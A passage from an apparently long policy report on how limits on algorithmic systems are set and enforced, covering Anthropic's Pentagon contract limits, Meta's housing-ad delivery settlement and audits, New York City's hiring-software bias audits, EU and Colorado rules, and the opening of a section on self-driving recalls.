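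Amodei's answer does not suggest that anyone broke the contract. The limit covers weapons that act without a human decision, so using Claude to help people choose targets would probably have been allowed. But Anthropic has to rely on the Pentagon to know that a human decided, and that decision can take very different amounts of time. According to Newsweek, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If 20 officers had split the targets and worked around the clock, they could have spent about 29 minutes on each one. Two officers would have had less than three minutes. A human would have been involved in the decision either way, much as naviHealth's employees made every coverage decision while under pressure to follow the software.

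Asking questions was also risky. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. He was referring to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. If a company cannot see how a customer uses its product, and the customer treats questions as hostile, the company will probably learn of a breach only from a leak or news report.

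Anthropic could try to enforce its limits by training Claude to refuse forbidden tasks, but Claude often could not recognise them. A request to identify the vehicles in an image looks the same whether the answer will inform an analyst or guide a missile, and mass surveillance can consist of millions of ordinary searches. This training also has a legal drawback. The D.C. Circuit counted the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as a reason to exclude it, so the more enforceable kind of limit also makes a supplier look unreliable.

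An inspector with a security clearance could check compliance with the limits without giving Anthropic any control over operations. The inspector could sample the Pentagon's records, including the risk scores that Claude Gov already produces, and report only whether the uses stayed within the contract. The Pentagon would have to agree to this, and it has little reason to while other companies ask for less. Even the contracts are hard for outsiders to see. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

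### Why the limits held and what weakened them

Google's pledge depended on pressure from its staff. In 2018 the company badly needed AI researchers, who could threaten to leave over a contract that was still small, and their protest made embarrassing headlines. The resulting pledge lasted more than six years. But it was a promise to the public that Google could change without anyone else's consent, so the company could delete it once defence contracts had grown and rivals had started to compete for them. Employees still resigned in 2026, but by then Google had decided it could do without them.

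Anthropic's limits had a firmer basis because they were in a contract, which the Pentagon could not change without the company's agreement. The Pentagon also needed Claude enough to spend months negotiating. Anthropic's leaders had also tied the limits to the company's identity, telling the court that dropping them would "erode the very purpose" for which they had founded it. Giving way would have damaged their standing with staff and the public.

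The strength of a contract term depends on the supplier's ability to walk away and the customer's need for the product. By August 2026, the Pentagon had three other models on its platform, and Hegseth had told Anthropic months earlier that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to the tensions over Project Maven. The result for the military was also similar, since it found other suppliers both times. The two companies' limits determined whose software the Pentagon used, but there is no public evidence that the limits stopped it from doing anything it wanted.

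## Meta's housing advertisements: a numerical target set by a settlement

In 2022 Meta and the US Justice Department settled a case by agreeing to a limit on the software that decides who sees housing advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. The limit would include numbers, so outsiders could check, at least in part, whether Meta was meeting it. Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was keeping to its limits. The numbers also avoided the problem that the New Mexico judge later found in the state's requests, which were not measurable.

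### How an auction skews an audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, such as all adults in Chicago, and a budget. The budget rarely covers everyone, so Meta's software decides which members of the audience see the advertisement. Whenever a user's screen has space for one, the software holds an auction among the advertisements aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the competitors:

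total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually chooses the bids too, using the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a landlord's advertisement bids $2 for a click, and Meta predicts a 3% chance that Ann will click and a 1% chance that Ben will. If we ignore the quality score, the advertisement is worth $0.06 in Ann's auction and $0.02 in Ben's. If the best rival advertisement is worth $0.04 in both, Ann sees the landlord's advertisement and Ben doesn't, although the landlord targeted them both. If the predictions are usually higher for women than for men, mostly women will see the advertisement.

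Prices can also skew who sees an ad. Some groups cost more to reach because more advertisers compete for them, so a small budget mostly buys views from everyone else.

### The 2019 experiments

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happened on Facebook. The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, which Facebook displayed millions of times. They compared advertisements that had the same target audience but different budgets, words or pictures. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers built audiences in which a person's location indicated their race.

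An advertisement's budget alone affected the share of men in its audience. The same advertisement reached an audience that was more than 55% male with a very low budget and less than 45% male with a high budget.

An advertisement's content had a far larger effect on who saw it. Bodybuilding advertisements could reach an audience that was over 80% men, and cosmetics advertisements one that was over 90% women. The audience could be over 85% Black for hip-hop advertisements and over 80% white for country music ones.

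To test whether Facebook was simply responding to the first viewers' clicks, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the advertisements differently depending on the hidden picture, so its software was probably classifying the image and predicting who would respond to it.

The researchers then advertised real jobs and homes. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Some housing advertisements reached an audience that was over 72% Black, while others reached one that was about 51% Black. These figures describe a small set of advertisements, and the researchers did not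 claim that they were typical. They show that an advertiser could target everyone equally and still reach a skewed audience.

Someone who never sees a vacant flat advertised cannot apply for it and will not know that they missed it, whereas few people lose much by not seeing a cosmetics advertisement.

### The 2022 settlement

The Fair Housing Act bars discrimination in housing, including in advertising, on grounds such as race, religion, sex, disability and family status. Critics of Facebook first focused on how advertisers could choose who saw their advertisements. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing advertisements that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". In March 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and agreed to remove such targeting options from housing advertisements.

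That month the US housing department brought a charge against Facebook that also covered delivery, the part that Facebook controls. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination. Ali and colleagues published their results in April. By January 2023, Meta had acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an advertisement, even without demographic targeting (Meta, 2023).

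The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, and filed a settlement the same day. It was the department's first case against algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, which was the most the Act allowed and equals about 18 seconds of the company's current revenue. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Meta denied any wrongdoing.

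The prospect of a long lawsuit better explains why Meta agreed to change its advertising system than the penalty, which was too small to be the reason. The June agreement contained no numerical targets and gave the two sides until December to negotiate them. If they failed, the whole settlement would lapse and both would return to their earlier legal positions. If they succeeded, it would last until June 27, 2026, and the department would not sue Meta over the same allegations during that time.

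Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing. This tool found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and Meta had created it under the 2019 settlement as a safer version of an older tool. Imana and colleagues report that an outside audit found it still produced demographic bias. That failure is a good reason to measure who sees an advertisement instead of only restricting what advertisers can choose.

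### How Meta measures and narrows the gap

Meta built the Variance Reduction System, which compares the eligible audience for a housing advertisement with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who was shown the housing advertisement.

The system weights each eligible person by the number of advertisements they saw in those 30 days. It then takes each group's share of that total, subtracts the group's share of the views of the housing advertisement, and ignores whether the answer is positive or negative:

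gap = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − actual share|

The settlement's term for this gap is "variance", which has a different meaning in statistics. The gap is the smallest share of views that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match.

Suppose a landlord targets 500 women and 500 men. Over the past month, the women saw an average of 60 advertisements each and the men saw 40, so the eligible shares are 60% and 40%. Meta then shows the landlord's advertisement 2,000 times, 1,500 of them to women.

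| | Eligible share | Actual share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Men | 40% | 25% | 15 points |

The gap is ½ × (15 + 15) = 15%. Moving 100 views from women to men would reduce it to 10%, and moving 300 would remove it.

The men make up half of the landlord's target audience but only 40% of the baseline, because they saw fewer advertisements. The weighting is partly reasonable, because Meta has few chances to show advertisements to someone who rarely opens its apps. But it also means a group that uses the apps less can see fewer housing advertisements without creating a gap.

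Meta uses the sex people state in their profiles. It does not ask about race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas using US census statistics, and sorts people into four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. It adds random noise to the totals to make it harder to work out an individual's estimated race.

The system repeats the measurement during a campaign and narrows the gap by changing bids. In the auction for Ben's attention, multiplying the landlord's bid by 2.5 would raise the advertisement's value from 0.02 to 0.05, enough to beat the rival at 0.04. Multiplying the bid for Ann by 0.6 would instead lower the advertisement's value to 0.036, and it would lose that auction. Either change narrows the gap, but only the first shows the flat to someone new.

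The part of the software that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the gap, but not anyone's sex or race. It has learned from past data whether raising or lowering the bid is likely to narrow the gap. This method can work only if the summary contains information that correlates with sex and race. Meta does not tell advertisers how the system has changed their bids.

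Meta still used the same auction formula to rank housing advertisements by bid, predicted response and quality, but with a new constraint on the resulting audience.

### The targets and the reviewer's results

In a letter to the court in January 2023, the Justice Department (2023) set out the agreed targets. They did not require a small gap for every advertisement. They required a minimum share of housing advertisements to have a gap of no more than 10%, and a lower minimum share to have one of no more than 5%. The shares rose in three stages, at the end of April, August and December 2023. For advertisements with more than 1,000 views, the first and last targets and Meta's results were:

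| Gap | April 2023 target | April 2023 result | December 2023 target | May–August 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second set of targets, mostly a few points lower, covered all housing advertisements with at least 300 views. Meta met those too.

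Meta helped write these targets. During the negotiations it tested the system, reported its progress every month and worked towards proposing its own targets. It therefore knew roughly what the system could do before it committed to any targets, so its success is unsurprising. The targets also stopped rising after December 2023, although the 2024 results suggest that Meta could have met stricter ones.

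The results in the table come from Guidehouse, a consulting firm that served as the outside reviewer. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. In Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), its calculations match Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on every target. But Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so if Meta had miscounted the views, both sets of results would have contained the same error.

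Guidehouse repeated Meta's calculations and also tested its method on artificial data. It found that the results depended on the confidence threshold for assigning someone to a racial group. It also found that Meta had left out some ad views, such as those by users whose postal area it did not know. Guidehouse judged that Meta's choices were reasonable and that the omissions were too small to change the outcome.

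If Meta had missed a target once, it would have had to explain why and how it would fix the problem. After two misses in a row, the parties could have started a formal dispute, which could have ended with a judge imposing "any remedy authorized by law or equity". The settlement did not set an automatic fine for missing a target.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running each advertisement twice, once with the system on and once with it off, for 24 hours and $20 each time. Meta rejects housing advertisements that are not labelled as housing, so the researchers could not turn the system off for a real one by removing its label. Instead they used advertisements for other things, including golf, a hair product and two universities, and labelled one copy of each as housing to turn the system on. They built the audiences from North Carolina voter records,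 which list race and sex, and ran 36 pairs of advertisements.

Half of the pairs measured race. In all 18 of these, the racial gap was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 it fell below 5%. The gap for sex was below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs even without the system, so the system had less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences that the system produced. This may understate the gaps with the system on, but the change in the audience does not depend on that estimate. Black users accounted for 60 to 65% of the views of the hair product advertisement without the system and 43 to 44% with it.

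The system also made advertising less efficient. On average, advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people with it on, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair product advertisement, both groups saw less of it. In those cases the gap shrank through what researchers call levelling down, in which the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing.

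This cost falls mainly on advertisers and on the people who miss the advertisement. A landlord with $20 to spend pays Meta $20 whichever method Meta uses, so Meta has little direct financial reason to look for a cheaper one.

Splitting an advertiser's budget by race and gender seems to be a cheaper method. Imana and colleagues split $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single $20 campaign with Meta's system on. The researchers suggest that Meta could split budgets for advertisers using its existing estimates of race. However, dividing a budget this way uses race more explicitly than adjusting bids with software that never receives a user's race, and Meta's lawyers might worry that it would invite a new discrimination claim.

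### The voluntary extension to jobs and credit

The settlement covered only housing, but Meta chose to apply the system to employment and credit advertisements as well. Austin (2023) announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Meta had done so in the United States by October 2023. Meta did not publish targets for these advertisements, and no court could enforce any.

Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product advertisement in each of the three ways and compared the audiences:

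| Label | Share of views that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None (system off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit (voluntary) | 55–60% |
| Housing (required by the settlement) | 43–44% |

The racial gap stayed above 10% under the voluntary labels. This is unusually direct evidence of how a legal duty differs from a promise, because the company, the advertisement and the stated method were the same in both cases. The evidence covers only one advertisement and three audiences, and Meta had spent longer refining the system for housing. But Meta already had software that could achieve a smaller gap, and the simplest explanation is that it applied that software less strictly where no one could enforce a numerical target.

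### Does a narrow target invite narrow compliance?

Goodhart's law can apply to legal targets too. The settlement was meant to give people a fairer chance of seeing homes, but its target measured something narrower in several ways.

The settlement's measure counted views instead of people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the baseline is half men and half women, the measured gap is zero, although 99 more men than women have seen the advertisement.

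The target also counted every advertisement equally, however many people saw it. Meta could leave a racial gap above 10% in up to 19% of advertisements with more than 1,000 views, and could choose which ones. Lacking data on housing advertisements, the researchers estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political advertisements with 1.3 billion views in total. The most-viewed 19% accounted for 79% of the views. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the target while leaving the gap uncorrected for most views.

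There is no evidence that Meta did this, but neither source could easily have revealed it. The researchers' test advertisements averaged about 1,500 views, so they are weak evidence about large campaigns. Guidehouse could have checked whether the advertisements that missed the threshold were unusually large, and the researchers recommend that reviewers do so.

The target covered sex and estimated race, but not religion, disability or family status, which the Act also protects. An advertisement could have missed most parents of young children without affecting Meta's results against the target.

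The narrow target also limited the review. Guidehouse could ask for more information and, if Meta refused, the dispute could go to the court. But Guidehouse was entitled only to what it needed to verify the targets. Because the targets did not cover price or the number of people reached, it received no information on costs. The public learned about the fall in reach from academics who bought their own advertisements.

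These are serious flaws, but the comparison with jobs and credit suggests that a vaguer duty would have achieved less. A future settlement could address most of them by counting people instead of views, setting separate targets for small and large campaigns, and forbidding Meta from narrowing a gap by reducing total views. Each addition would give the company one more point to bargain over, so a regulator might have to accept a looser threshold in exchange for a better measure.

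Two proposals would change the objective Meta uses to decide who sees these advertisements, whereas the settlement only limited that objective's effects. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, published by the nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) proposes asking users which advertisements about economic opportunities they want, and acting on their answers instead of the platform's judgement of relevance. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for housing, jobs and credit.

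### After the settlement expired

The settlement and the court's power to enforce the targets both ended on June 27, 2026. The agreement did not require Meta to keep the system running afterwards, and Meta does not appear to have said publicly whether it has.

The settlement required a review every four months, which should have produced about ten by the time it expired. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only five, and the fifth covers the period to August 2024. Guidehouse may have completed the others, but the page does not show whether Meta met its targets in the last 22 months of the agreement.

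Meta has some reasons to keep the system. It has already paid to build it, and advertisers bear most of the running cost. The department gave up only the claims it had when the settlement took effect in June 2022, and its promise not to sue has expired. If Meta switched the system off and the old skew returned, the government could sue again over the later conduct, provided it wanted to and could show that the skew had returned.

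Meta could also keep the system but loosen it, as it seems to have done for jobs and credit, and still truthfully say that it uses the system for housing. Anyone who can buy advertisements on Facebook could look for such a change by repeating the 2025 experiment, which would cost $1,440 for all 36 pairs at $20 an advertisement.

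## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Meta's settlement set numerical targets for who saw its housing advertisements, and an outside firm checked the results. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, also relies on numbers and outside examiners but sets no target. Employers must publish how often their hiring software selects people of each sex and race, and the law leaves it to readers to act on the figures.

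Hiring software usually ranks applicants by a prediction. Some products predict who will do the job well, using data on employees whom managers already rate highly. Others predict whom a recruiter would choose to interview. Both predictions are proxies for good work and can reproduce old preferences. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that learned from past applications to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Local Law 144 does not regulate what the software predicts, which the vendor generally chooses, or the threshold, which the employer often chooses (for example, interviewing only the top 5%).

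### What the law requires

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules recognise three ways for this to happen: the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

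This definition leaves out a lot of software. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a work sample 30% each, the law applies. If it cuts the score to 30% and raises the others to 35% each, the law doesn't apply, although the score can still determine who gets the job.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties:

- An independent auditor must examine the tool for bias every year. Anyone who helped to develop, sell or use the tool does not count as independent.
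- The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
- It must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to ask for an alternative selection process, but the rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) does not require the employer to provide one. Applicants can ask in writing what data the tool uses and where the data came from. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the employer has 30 days to answer unless it already publishes this information on its website.

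Penalties start at $500 and can reach $1,500 per violation per day. If the city counted one violation a day, using an unaudited tool for a year could cost an employer up to about $550,000.

### The impact ratio

The audit's main result is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

In this invented example, an employer's software chooses which applicants to interview:

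| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Group B | 250 | 45 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Someone in group B was 60% as likely to be selected as someone in group A. Auditors must calculate this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The combinations matter because a tool can be fair to women and to Black applicants on average while rejecting most Black women.

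Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.60 would have complied and could go on using the software.

A well-known benchmark, the four-fifths rule, comes from a guideline that US federal agencies have used since 1978. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group. Group B would need 60 selections instead of 45 to reach 0.80. A lower ratio does not automatically break the law, because an employer can defend the method by showing that the job requires it. A gap may also matter at ratios above 0.80 if the pool of applicants is very large.

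Official support for the guideline may be weakening. According to a June 2026 federal memo described in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), enforcement based on unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. Plaintiffs in private lawsuits can still use unequal outcomes as evidence.

Many tools give scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, which can hide a gap at the top. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, but group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower:

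| Who counts as selected | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the median | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Top 5% of all applicants | 6% | 4% | 0.66 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. An employer that interviewed only the top 5% would have a ratio of 0.66, but the published summary would not show it.

The ratio also doesn't measure how well the software identifies capable workers. Choosing applicants by lottery, for example, would produce ratios close to 1 in a large pool. The required calculations leave out age and disability.

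### How many employers published audits

Soon after enforcement began, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check employers' websites as a job applicant would. Their 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, reports that 18 of 391 employers (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research that found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

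These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell which employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them and do not have to explain a decision that it doesn't. Wright and colleagues called this situation "null compliance".

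Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported ratios above 0.80. Hiring software may be mostly even-handed, but employers also have good reason to keep bad results private, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.60 as evidence. An employer that expects such a result can stop using the tool, give its score too little weight for the law to apply, or publish nothing and risk a fine. Only the first option protects applicants, and the risk of a fine has been small.

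### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, described the city's first two years of enforcement as "ineffective". The city mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, to ask about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

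The department received very few complaints and had not looked into why. The law's design probably explains some of this, because applicants who get no notice have no reason to suspect that software rejected them. Employers that tell applicants nothing are therefore the most likely to escape complaints.

The city had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data. Neither review shows what companies that had not published audits were doing.

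The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, track whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 potential violations. The refusal to look for violations matters most, because an absence of complaints is weak evidence of compliance under this law.

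The department has become more assertive since Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over as commissioner in early 2026. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to businesses from the law firm WilmerHale, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and recommends that companies list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine was stressing enforcement of existing laws at the time of a City Council hearing in October. The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees (New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026)).

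Much of this activity has concerned prices, subscriptions and chatbots. The city does not appear to have announced a fine under Local Law 144, so employers still have little evidence that ignoring it is expensive.

### Whether vendors changed what their software predicts

No vendor appears to have said publicly that Local Law 144 led it to change its software's objective. Readers could not detect such a change from the published summaries, which give selection rates but not the quantity the software predicts. A vendor's impact ratios might improve from one year to the next because it changed its model or because different people applied.

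The law also puts its duties on employers and employment agencies, although vendors usually choose the software's objective. The audits would affect a vendor only if its customers cared about the ratio. Employers that buy software are probably best placed to use the audits, since they could compare products and refuse to buy one with a ratio of 0.60. An applicant who needs a job has much less choice. But each employer posts its summary on its own website, so a buyer has to search for the summaries separately. A searchable public register would be a cheap improvement.

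Vendors have changed their software for reasons other than the city's law. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, stopped analysing applicants' faces in early 2021, before the law passed. Campaigners had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, and HireVue said the facial analysis added little to its predictions.

The four-fifths guideline had a clearer effect on pymetrics, a company that assessed applicants by how they played simple computer games. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson and colleagues, describes how the company trained a model to find applicants who resembled a client's successful employees, then tested it against the guideline before letting the client use it. The researchers confirmed this by checking the code, though pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its staff were co-authors. The goal was still to find applicants who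 resembled good employees, with the guideline as a constraint. A vendor can build a threshold of 0.80 into its software, but a duty to publish the ratio, whatever it is, doesn't set a target.

Lawsuits may put more direct pressure on vendors than the audits do. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him and others. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used it, and in 2025 let the age discrimination claims proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. Workday denies the claims. If it loses, it will have a strong financial reason to examine how its software treats older people, which New York City's law does not require audits to do.

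### Objections from employers and vendors

BSA, a trade group whose members include Workday and Microsoft, objected before the law took effect that AI auditing was too new to have agreed standards or a professional body to oversee it. The objection has held up fairly well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could reach different results on the same tool. But standards rarely develop before anyone has to use them, and the rules specify the central calculation.

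Data are a more practical problem. Many applicants decline to give their race or sex, and the city's guidance does not allow auditors to estimate the missing data, as Meta did for its housing advertisements. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and reliability among the main difficulties they met in building software for these audits. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells auditing services, so they have an interest in the audits continuing but not in exaggerating how hard they are.

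Small employers may have too few applicants for the ratio to be reliable. If a tool selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1. The rules allow auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and to pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. Pooling makes the figures steadier and the audit cheaper, but an employer's published ratio may then mostly describe other companies' applicants.

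Employers also complain that the ratio ignores qualifications. If a smaller share of one group holds a licence that the job requires, even a perfect tool would select a smaller share of that group. This is a good reason not to treat a low ratio as proof of discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not treat it as proof. Employers can also publish an explanation beside the ratio.

### The European Union's postponed duties

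Two broader laws go beyond publishing a ratio, but neither was fully in force for hiring software in early December 2026.

The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk and sets its strictest requirements for them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page explaining the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. Vendors of such systems will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check their training data for bias and take steps to correct it, keep technical records, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

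These duties apply to the company that builds the model, so they could affect the choice of target in a way that Local Law 144 does not. A vendor whose software learned from biased past decisions would have to deal with the bias before selling the software. But like Local Law 144, the Act sets no minimum impact ratio. It also lets most vendors of hiring software assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an outside auditor.

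The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them for hiring systems to December 2, 2027, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The duties themselves did not change. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, dismisses the changes as cosmetic and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

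Since February 2025 the Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants. A vendor therefore cannot sell European employers a tool that rates how enthusiastic a candidate looks on video, even if the rating predicts performance well.

Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that employers can also take on a vendor's duties when they repurpose someone else's AI system for a high-risk use. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs could be legally responsible for the ranking as if it had built the product.

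### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions. It never took effect. On May 14, 2026, the state repealed it and replaced it with a narrower law (LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026)), which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

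Colorado's new law still covers more hiring software than New York City's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that it applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. The employer that cut the weight of its software's score to 30% would escape the New York law but probably not Colorado's.

| | New York City | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
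| When it covers hiring software | The output outweighs other factors or overrules them | The output has a real effect on the decision | The software is meant for recruitment, with some exceptions |
| Main duty | Yearly outside audit, with published ratios | Notice, and an explanation after a rejection | Risk management, data checks and human oversight |
| Minimum impact ratio | None | None | None |
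| Start date | July 2023 | January 2027 | December 2027 |

A rejected applicant in Colorado will be entitled to a plain-language explanation of the software's role in the decision, and can ask how to correct wrong personal data. An applicant could use this to fix an error such as the software recording two years of experience instead of twelve. The law does not let people correct scores or predictions, so it would not help someone who scored badly on accurate data.

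The state had not settled all the details by late October. The attorney general's office published draft rules that month and told businesses that it would focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this assurance is not binding, and asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The request is understandable, since the final rules were likely to appear only shortly before January. But a delay that long would leave Colorado without any of these protections in force more than three years after it passed its first law.

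Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is suspended as a result. The attorney general has continued to write the rules, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan was still advising companies to prepare for January 1.

California's new rules on automated decisions start the same day and, unlike the other laws, give employers a reason to ask vendors for evidence of accuracy as well as fairness. Businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer. An employer need not offer either if it uses the software only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the software does this without unlawful discrimination. The rules apply only where no person is meaningfully involved in the decision, so an employer can also avoid them by having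 a manager with real authority review each result.

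## Tesla and Waymo: safety recalls that change driving rules

None of the laws on hiring software sets a minimum impact ratio. US car safety law has gone further and led manufacturers to remove individual decision rules from their software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, can make a manufacturer recall a car because of how its software drives. The manufacturer can often carry out the recall with an update sent over the internet.

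Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates but needs an attentive driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis.

### How a car trades speed against caution

Driving software constantly chooses between manoeuvres, such as stopping, creeping forward or changing lanes. One common design multiplies each option's expected delay, discomfort and risk by separate weights, adds up the results, and picks the option with the lowest total.

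Suppose a self-driving car reaches a stop sign at an empty junction. Rolling through would save two seconds but add a 2-in-10-million chance of a collision. The car will roll through if its designers count a collision as less bad than 10 million seconds (about 116 days) of delay, and stop if they count it as worse. A rule that the car must always stop at stop signs would make the comparison unnecessary. Newer systems learn much of their driving from recordings of people, so the trade-off also depends on which drivers a company chooses to imitate.

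Companies have commercial reasons to make cars more assertive. A robotaxi that finishes trips sooner can carry more passengers a day, and hesitation annoys both passengers and the drivers behind. Tesla's customers can switch FSD off if it drives more slowly than they would. In late 2025 a Waymo product executive told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that it needed to do so to expand in San Francisco.

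But a serious crash can cost a company far more than hesitant driving. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

### Tesla's rolling stop

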